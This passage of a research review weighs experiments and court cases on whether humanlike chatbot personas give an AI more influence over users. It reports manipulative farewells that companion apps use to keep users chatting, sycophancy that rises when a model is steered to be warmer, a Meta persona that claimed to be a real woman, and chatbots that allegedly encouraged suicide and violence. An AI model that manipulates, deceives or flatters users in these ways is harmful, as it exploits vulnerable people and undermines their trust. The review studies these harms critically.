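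The trust ratings weigh slightly against the idea that humanlike personas add influence. People who thought the assistant was honest and unbiased lost more confidence in the experts. Holding that kind of trust constant, people who felt secure and comfortable relying on the assistant lost less. But participants gave these ratings after making their decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect those decisions.

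### Trusting a chatbot with money

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment had a much larger sample, of 2,400 people in six countries, and a stronger version of the persona. All participants chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics, and all knew it was an AI. The researchers varied two sets of features, each of which could be high or low:

- Design characteristics covered presentation. The humanlike version had a name (Alex in English), a human emoji as its picture, an informal style, and replies of uneven speed and length. The other had a robot emoji and gave steady, neutral replies.
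- Conversational sociability covered behaviour. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted its personality to the user. The other was factual and kept to the task.

The chatbot with both sets of humanlike features is a reasonable approximation of Maya in her first five minutes. People rated it 0.386 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the chatbot with neither (interval 0.251 to 0.522). Each set alone produced about half of this increase. People didn't find the humanlike version more intelligent, competent or conscious.

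To measure trust, the researchers had people play a game in which points counted towards a small cash bonus. Each player had 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI. The points sent would triple, and the AI would decide how many to give back. Players knew the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. The game is closer to Maya's situation with her fund than most trust questionnaires are, since players were handing money to a system whose goal differed from theirs.

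The persona made essentially no difference to how much participants sent. The effect was d = 0.002, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Further tests ruled out an effect as large as d = 0.2, which most researchers would call small. Self-reported trust didn't rise overall either.

This is the best evidence for the sceptics in this group of experiments. The main doubt is whether it applies outside the game. A few minutes of talking about cooking gives people little reason to feel loyal to a chatbot. Participants were also told that the chatbot was acting in its own interest, a warning Maya's users would not get, and this may have cancelled any goodwill the persona had built.

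People sent more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because it wrote more and they responded in kind. The software ended every conversation after four or five minutes, so people sent messages more often rather than talking for longer. This modestly supports the idea that a persona helps an AI get people's attention, even when it doesn't make them trust it more.

The averages may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people who talked to more humanlike versions wrote more, were more willing to use the AI again, were more likely to see it as a friend, and said they trusted it more. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but an unsociable manner tended to reduce people's willingness to use the AI again, sense of friendship and reported trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a humanlike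 machine is inauthentic because they are more familiar with such machines.

If these differences are real, they support the intermediate view that personas matter a lot for some people and hardly at all for most. But each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers made 108 comparisons (three humanlike versions against the plain one, on six outcomes, in six countries). Even if no version had any effect, about five of those comparisons would look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, so Brazil is not yet an established exception, but it is a good place to run the next experiment.

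Reani and colleagues' experiment with a financial adviser had a similar overall result. Neither the adviser's photo, its name nor its tone had a significant effect on trust. The researchers' conclusion, mentioned earlier, that human-likeness makes people more trusting is based on a correlation, in which people who found the adviser more humanlike also trusted it more. Some of them may have liked the adviser and rated it highly on everything. People who found it more humanlike also saw slightly more risk in its recommendation overall (r = 0.10), so the experiment is weaker evidence for the influence of personas than the researchers' conclusion suggests.

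### Asking for donations

The few experiments so far don't show that a persona helps more with donation requests than with policy arguments, though we might expect it to because a donation request is closer to asking for a favour.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the UK and EU chat for three minutes with Alex, a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Alex had one of eight personalities, each a combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

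Donations didn't differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). People gave slightly more to pessimistic versions of Alex, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), although they found those versions less trustworthy and less competent. The pessimistic versions also made people feel worse. If the difference in donations is real, an unpleasant character can raise money by making people feel bad about displaced animals, which is quite unlike how Maya is supposed to work.

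The manipulation partly failed. In a separate check, only 59% of people correctly identified whether Alex was meant to be authoritative or submissive, and fewer than a quarter recognised the submissive versions that were also optimistic. A more important limitation is that every version had a name and a personality, so the experiment doesn't show how a plain text box without them would have done.

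Genç and colleagues also found that people who felt closer to Alex gave more. Each extra point of closeness on a seven-point scale was associated with about €1 more, a large amount when the maximum was €10. This would be expected if feeling close to a persona makes people give more. But people rated their closeness after donating, so giving more may have made them feel closer to Alex. Generous people may also be quicker to feel close to anyone.

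Two earlier studies of chatbots that ask for donations had different results. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), an experiment with 76 people, found that a persona made a chatbot seem more human but didn't make people more willing to donate, and that its name and personal story led to more negative attitudes. Genç and colleagues cite *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), in which chatbots that people perceived as human got more donations. This second result is more relevant to a scammer's bot that hides what it is than to Maya, because it concerns people who thought a human was asking rather than people who knew they were talking to a machine.

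*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that people can deal with artificial agents much as they do with humans when there is a task to complete, but show them less moral concern and less generosity. Favours may therefore be hard for an AI to get. A request that relies on people caring about Maya starts at a disadvantage compared with the same request from a human friend. The meta-analysis doesn't show how much of that disadvantage a persona could remove.

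*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot's personality also had little effect. 113 people divided resources in scenarios about fitness, nutrition and investment, then reconsidered their choices after talking to a GPT-4 chatbot. Instructing the chatbot to be extroverted, assertive and expressive had no significant effect on whether people followed its advice. Giving it information about the user, including transcripts of their earlier conversations, did have a significant effect, as did giving it detailed information about the options.

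The sample was small, and Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge that the personality instructions were a weaker manipulation than the others. The result for user information also conflicts with larger experiments in which tailoring had very little effect. If it holds up, what Maya remembers about people may matter more than her manner, and a text box with the same memory would have most of her advantage.

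### Telling people who wrote the message

Researchers can also keep a message the same and change only whether people think a machine or a person wrote it. This is a bigger change than making a machine's tone friendlier.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people's attitudes changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

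Other studies have found different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people are often more sceptical of content labelled as AI-written. In one experiment it describes, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, and the gap was largest when the supposed human was an expert. In another, telling people that an AI had written messages matched to their traits made little difference.

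Some of this disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Asking people how persuasive an argument is invites them to express their opinion of AI, while measuring their attitudes before and after the argument does not. Someone can rate an argument lower because a machine made it and still be persuaded by it.

Describing a product in human terms has similarly slight effects. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared humanlike and plain descriptions of technical systems. People chose the system described in humanlike terms as the one they would personally trust 56.5% of the time when the wording implied that it could think, and 47.3% of the time when the wording implied that it acted of its own accord. The second result isn't distinguishable from an even split.

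If readers find a machine about as persuasive as a human expert, an AI gains little on policy questions from merely resembling a human. The resemblance may matter more for closeness. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues described earlier, an AI created more closeness than human partners did only when people thought it was human. Studies that only change the label on a page of text can't test this, because their readers have nobody to feel close to.

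### Why the meta-analyses look more favourable

Taken alone, the meta-analyses give a more favorable picture of personas. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled 142 papers on text chatbots, with 41,642 participants, and found that humanlike cues had a positive effect of g = 0.36 (interval 0.27 to 0.44; g is nearly the same measure as d). *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey*, which covers 42 articles, also found that customers respond better to humanlike chatbots. *Talking body* cites an older meta-analysis of robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, which found that human-likeness increased trust.

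An effect of 0.36 would be large if it applied to persuasion. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people's change in confidence had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so an effect of 0.36 would be almost 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That is about the same as the total effect of an average plain chatbot in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments.

But Klein's average covers attitudes, perceptions, emotions, rapport, trust and behaviour, and some of these are much easier to change than others. A smiling avatar can make a customer service bot more pleasant without making anyone buy more. Many of the pooled studies also probably used scripted chatbots from before ChatGPT. A name and some small talk may improve a stilted script considerably but add less to GPT-4o, which is already chatty.

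*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, reports results closer to those of the recent experiments. It describes five studies of human-likeness, with an average of 197 participants. Several were experiments that found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. The clearest positive result came from a survey of people who already used a voice assistant, where those who saw it as more humanlike trusted its integrity more. As with Reani and colleagues' correlation, it isn't clear whether the perception or the trust came first.

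### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

Detecting small effects takes many participants, and researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The table gives the smallest effect that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. The last column converts that effect to a 0 to 100 scale, using the 24-point standard deviation from Yazan and colleagues.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable effect (d) | On a 0–100 scale |
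|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, all countries | 600 | 0.16 | 4 points |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, one country | 100 | 0.40 | 10 points |
| Reani and colleagues, one cue | 628 | 0.16 | 4 points |
| Genç and colleagues, optimistic or pessimistic | 180 | 0.30 | 7 points |
| Yazan and colleagues, warmth without tailoring | 102 | 0.40 | 10 points |
| *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* | 38 | 0.64 | 15 points |

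(Schimmelpfennig and colleagues calculated their own thresholds, and the figure for Yazan and colleagues is a conversion of theirs. The others come from the standard formula for two equal groups.)

None of these experiments is large enough to reliably detect a 2-point benefit from a persona, which would take roughly 2,300 people per group. A benefit that small would still be useful to anyone trying to influence millions of people. The experiments do make it unlikely that a light persona adds 10 points in a first conversation.

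Small manipulations also make null results harder to interpret. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, the friendly tone raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations, and the correlation between human-likeness and emotional trust was 0.59. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, the tone would increase emotional trust by only 0.18 × 0.59, or about 0.1 standard deviations, and the experiment would usually miss an effect that small. The lack of a significant effect is therefore roughly what we should expect whether or not seeming human creates trust.

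The manipulations are small partly because the plain versions already seem somewhat humanlike. People rated Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistant 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, and adding greetings and emojis raised this only to 5.4. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that GPT-4o has strong social skills even when instructed to stick to facts. This limits what we can learn from the experiments about the effects of seeming human in general, but it matters less for judging how much influence a persona adds. Real assistants without personas run on the same fluent models, so if a persona can add little to them, that supports the sceptics' view.

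The people in these experiments had no prior relationship with the chatbots and often talked to them for only three to five minutes. None of the experiments that measured decisions had a chatbot ask for help for its own sake. If Maya's influence depends on people having come to care about her, experiments like these would not detect it, however many people they recruited.

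## Whether weeks of companionship buy influence

A long relationship gives Maya more influence only if people bond more strongly with her persona than they would with the text box, and if that stronger bond makes them more willing to do what she asks. Researchers have tested the first condition fairly well, but there is very little evidence on the second.

### Turning warmth up and down

The best evidence on the bond comes from Kirk and colleagues, who needed a chatbot that would stay equally warm for a month whatever users said. They changed the model's internal workings rather than just telling it to be friendly, because a user could tell it to stop.

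A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. Adding the right numbers to the activations can change a trait of the model's writing, such as its warmth. Kirk and colleagues found suitable numbers for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as follows:

1. They had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each containing one reply that tried to build a relationship with the user and one that avoided doing so.
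2. They used these examples to find a list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at a particular layer made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely.
3. They repeated this for different layers and for a smaller model, then chose the vector that gave them the most control over warmth for the least damage to coherence. It acts at layer 31.
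4. During a conversation, the software adds a multiple of the vector at that layer. If *a* stands for the original activations, *v* for the vector and λ for the multiple, the new activations are *a* + λ*v*.

The trial used five versions of the model, with λ set to −1 (the coldest), −0.5, 0 (the unmodified model), +0.5 and +1 (the warmest). The warmest version may display emotion or talk about experiences it has supposedly had.

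In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering strength (λ) rose, with little change in coherence. The steering was also hard to undo. When simulated users asked the model to act more like a friend or more like a tool, strongly steered versions changed by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while models given only written instructions changed by about 4 points.

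The vector that made the model warmer also raised its score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ, but its warm versions were probably also more inclined to agree with people, which a chatbot can do without much of a persona.

### A month of daily conversations

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the 2,028 UK adults from their survey to the five versions. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and half debated UK policy. In a parallel study, another 1,506 people had a single session with the model and answered questions roughly a month later.

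The table compares people who used the two warm versions with people who used the two cold ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | What people rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Reliance | Wanting to consult the AI between sessions, and using its advice | +2.7 |
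| Self-disclosure | Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Friend or tool | Seeing the AI as more like a friend | +14.5 |
| Belief in AI consciousness | Whether AI is really conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

Warmth changed how people saw the AI much more than it changed their reliance on it. Reliance is the closest of these measures to influence, and the increase in it was only just statistically significant. Warmth had no detectable effect on how helpful people found the conversations.

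The topic of conversation made a bigger difference to reliance. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and 6.7 points higher on self-disclosure. Self-disclosure averaged 68 across the whole trial, so people were also fairly comfortable confiding in the cold versions. This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that people who bring their problems to a text box will tell it most of the same secrets. But Kirk and colleagues decided who would talk about personal matters. Outside a trial, a warm persona may prompt people to raise their problems in the first place.

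Memory had surprisingly little effect. Half the participants used a version that could access summaries of their earlier conversations, and they clearly noticed. Memory moved them about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend but did not affect how much they liked it. Warm versions also seemed to participants to remember more than cold ones, even when they had no memory.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a five-day experiment in which 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of them based on a long survey, and a third's had no information about them. Repeated contact changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was more than personalisation did. Some of Maya's apparent skill at building relationships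 may just come from people talking to the same chatbot every day.

### Less enjoyment and more attachment

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because they lost interest in the warm versions and grew more interested in the cold ones. This counts against the idea that a persona steadily gains influence over weeks, at least if its influence depends on people enjoying its company.

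Separation distress, a sign of attachment, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warm versions, even though people felt less and less understood. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. People who had used a warm version were also 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

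Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the AI for no extra pay, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one study or the other. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest, so the warm versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones.

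Most signs of attachment peaked at λ = +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. In *CompanionSim*, too, companionship behaviours slightly reduced people's trust in a chatbot's competence, mainly among women.

Ordinary assistants, at about λ = 0.28, are already close to the peak, so making them somewhat warmer would probably change attachment by much less than the amounts in the table. Moving from 0.28 to +0.5 covers only about a seventh of the distance between the average warm version and the average cold one, though we can't just divide the table's numbers by seven, because the effects don't increase in a straight line. A persona like Maya's might still do more, because steering a model's tone doesn't give it a face, a life story or years of shared history.

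### Who becomes attached

Kirk and colleagues also looked for a small group of very attached users by tracking how each person's enjoyment and separation distress changed over the month. For 23% of participants, distress rose while enjoyment fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate was one more for every 11 when they compared people who discussed personal topics with a warm version to people who debated policy with a cold one.

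These numbers give some support to the intermediate view that personas matter a lot for a few people. However, the classification counted any rise in distress and any fall in enjoyment, however small. Many people in this group may have changed only slightly, and they aren't necessarily the devoted users who might hand over their savings.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) gives a better clue to who the devoted users might be. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But people who wanted more company and support at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their dealings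 with family and friends more.

Guingrich and Graziano measured the desire for company before people knew which task they would get, so this desire could help identify susceptible users in advance. But the study didn't vary how humanlike Replika was. People who felt that Replika was changing their lives may have come to see it as more humanlike, rather than the other way round. "Affected" could also mean helped or harmed, since the measure didn't include the direction of the change. The comparison with word games doesn't show what effect a plain chatbot would have had.

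### Holding on to users who want to leave

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what happens when a user tries to leave. Of the existing research, their study comes closest to showing that a companion's emotional appeals benefit its operator.

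Researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps, 200 times per app. After four exchanges, it said goodbye, and they recorded the app's reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. None of the replies were manipulative on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation. More than half of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that leaving would hurt the companion.

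The difference between Flourish and the others suggests that companies can avoid this behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the other companies designed it on purpose. Their models may have learned it from fiction and role-play, where characters often beg each other to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either a slightly different plain farewell or one of the same five manipulative messages, then rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

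| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
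| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The increase looks so large partly because people who got a plain farewell sent almost nothing. Even the most effective tactic kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half longer.

The tactic that relied most on a supposed bond did worst. Jessie's plea that she existed only for the user held people for less than half as long as the hint, and it made them much keener to quit. People stayed after the hint mainly out of curiosity, while the other replies made them angry enough to write back. Guilt didn't explain the effect of any of the replies. Many people also replied out of politeness. Of those who kept writing after the plea, 54% responded courteously, often while repeating that they had to go.

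A plain text box could also arouse curiosity with a hint that there is one more thing to mention, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test one. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of the tactics without showing how much Jessie's persona added to it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a webinar summary of the research, reports that curiosity was less likely to keep people chatting when they perceived an intent to manipulate them. But the hint made people no keener to quit than a plain farewell did, so a company could use it without annoying many customers.

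The plea might work better on people who have known a companion for months. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but ten extra minutes is too little time to form a relationship. The researchers didn't test the plea, expecting guilt to have little effect between strangers. In a later theoretical paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that a companion's displays of distress draw on users' urge to care for others as well as on their own attachment. If so, leaving would feel like both losing a friend and neglecting one.

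*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) followed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, using interviews and diaries that recorded the chatbots' exact words. It concludes that the apps' features work together to manufacture intimacy. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much longer anyone stayed because of that intimacy.

### From attachment to compliance

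Maya needs people to move their savings, which is a much bigger request than staying in a chat for another minute, and nobody has shown that attachment to an AI would make them more likely to do it. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, raised the possibility that a system could use its rapport with a user, or what it had learned about them, to persuade them more effectively. A year later, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) still said only that attachment could make people more susceptible to harmful suggestions. It describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is using court documents and simulated conversations to study how attachment develops.

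There are reasons to expect companionship to increase influence. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which people accepted corrections from friends more readily than from strangers. Criminals also seem to believe that building trust is profitable. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which draws on accounts from 145 insiders at romance scam operations, reports that about 87% of the workforce makes contact with victims and builds trust before senior specialists take over to extract the money. But these victims think they are talking to a human who cares about them, and Maya's users do not.

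The same paper describes the experiment closest to the one we need. For a week, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners, one human and one an AI posing as human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 of them (46%) and the human persuaded 4 (18%). Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

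This shows that an AI can build trust over a week and then get people to do something. We can't tell whether the trust was the reason, because the two partners recommended different apps and the AI was much more attentive in its messages. We also can't tell how an AI without a persona would have done, because the comparison was between an AI and a human. An AI that admitted to being an AI might have had less success.

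A smaller study did vary warmth over several weeks and measured what people did. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people an exercise coach on WhatsApp for six weeks, in three versions that differed only in empathy. People struggled to tell the versions apart and often found the unempathetic one more engaging and useful. Even so, their daily steps increased more with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster. If a larger study found the same result, it would mean that warmth can influence people who hardly notice it, and that questionnaires about trust could miss the effect. With only 13 people, the result could easily be chance. The participants also presumably wanted to exercise more, so the coach was encouraging them to do something they already wanted to do.

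*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that people were losing some control over their own beliefs, values or actions to an AI assistant. Among conversations that carried this risk, the signs were more common when the user was attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority. But people who are struggling may both become attached and hand over their decisions, without one causing the other.

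A large public dataset may help with some of these questions. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. After each conversation, they rated how human it had felt and how far it had changed their opinion, and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity. Carrillo and colleagues did not analyse persuasion, but other researchers could use the data to check whether people who found the AI more human became more generous over the month. However, the study did not vary the persona, and the models were poor companions because they were instructed to point out fallacies in people's arguments and never to let anyone change the subject.

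Kirk and colleagues may already have better data. Each week, their participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked with it about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because participants were randomly assigned to warm or cold versions, the results could show whether warmth gives an AI more influence over what people do with real money, and whether that influence grows as people become attached. The researchers left these results for a separate paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Even that paper would not settle the question for Maya, because many people are happy to give a few pounds to charity, while her users would have to act against their own interests.

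## Companion chatbots in cases of violence and self-harm

Some people have harmed themselves or others after long conversations with a chatbot. Researchers couldn't ethically try to cause such outcomes in a trial, so the evidence comes from courts and journalists. What we can learn about personas from a case depends on the chatbot's character, the state the person was already in, and whether the chatbot proposed, encouraged or merely went along with the harmful act.

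### Lovers and fictional characters

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. Three weeks earlier he had joined Replika and created a companion called Sarai, which he came to treat as his girlfriend.

Chail's case is the best documented, because the court heard six days of psychiatric evidence. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. He bought the crossbow in November, before he first used Replika. By late December he was psychotic and depressed, and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app.

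Sarai seems to have encouraged the attack and then helped to end it. It told Chail that it didn't think he was mad or delusional. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise", according to news reports of the trial. Three days before the attack, it reassured him that he could go earlier than planned. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that account.

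Chail also told a psychiatrist that he had been strongly motivated by the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife, a motive that a chatbot without a persona could hardly have given him. However, he had experienced a female figure since childhood and thought she and the app were the same being, so Replika may have given a new form to something he already imagined. He received a nine-year sentence, which Rodrigues reported in *Eastern Eye* would begin in a high-security psychiatric hospital.

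In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a father of two in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. In messages his widow showed journalists, Eliza wrote like a jealous lover and described the two of them living together in paradise. By her account, he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save the planet, and the chatbot encouraged him. She believes he would still be alive without the chatbot, but no court seems to have examined the case.

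Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic and sexual role-play on Character.AI, mainly with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. After he started using the app, a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. According to press accounts of the chats, the character discouraged him when he first mentioned suicide. In their last exchange, he asked whether he could "come home" to it, and it urged him to. He apparently meant dying, but the model may have been continuing the romantic role-play.

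His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbots caused his death, and a judge let most of her claims proceed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether she was right. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026.

Thongbue Wongbandue's case is different because the chatbot proposed the act that led to his death. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey with lasting cognitive problems after a stroke, had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious persona created by Meta. It repeatedly told him it was a real woman, suggested meeting and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he hurried out to catch a train there, fell, and died of his injuries. The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the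 messages. Meta declined to comment on the death.

A chatbot without a persona can't claim to be a woman waiting in her flat. This is probably the clearest real case of a persona leading someone to do something he would not otherwise have done. But it depended on a cognitively impaired man believing he was talking to a human, whereas Maya's users know she is an AI.

### General assistants

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for his parents, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within months. By late autumn he had told it that life was meaningless and that he found it calming to know he could end his life.

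The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, told him he didn't owe anyone his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. It also quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother knew only the side Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to. If these allegations are accurate, ChatGPT did much more than agree with him.

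OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, he had also told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Both sides could be quoting accurately, since they have thousands of chats to choose from.

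In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reports. The chatbot allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that he had a divine purpose, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had a long history of psychological problems and called the chatbot Bobby. The chats that have become public don't discuss killing her, so as far as outsiders know, ChatGPT endorsed the beliefs behind the killing but didn't propose it.

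A lawsuit in California state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and another, which Soelberg's estate filed in federal court, concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case continued, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

Many later cases also involve ChatGPT rather than a companion app:

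- Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but didn't tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Further suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's advice to report the account. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).
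- Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, as Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports.
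- The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, says ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports his claim that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in just three sessions.

The accusation about Tumbler Ridge is largely that OpenAI ignored a warning, so the case may provide little evidence of how a chatbot influences people. Habib's father describes the influence of an idea, which a chatbot can repeat without much of a persona.

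By the start of December 2026, none of the suits against OpenAI had produced a finding that ChatGPT caused a death. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve of them in February. By July, about two dozen suits alleged that ChatGPT had led people to harm themselves or others. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on a single day in October.

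### Agreement as a rival explanation

The table compares the six best-known cases. Entries for Raine and Soelberg rest on allegations that no court has tested.

| Person | The chatbot's character | Who first raised the act | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | Romantic companion | Chail, before he had the app | Encouraged him, but also told him to live |
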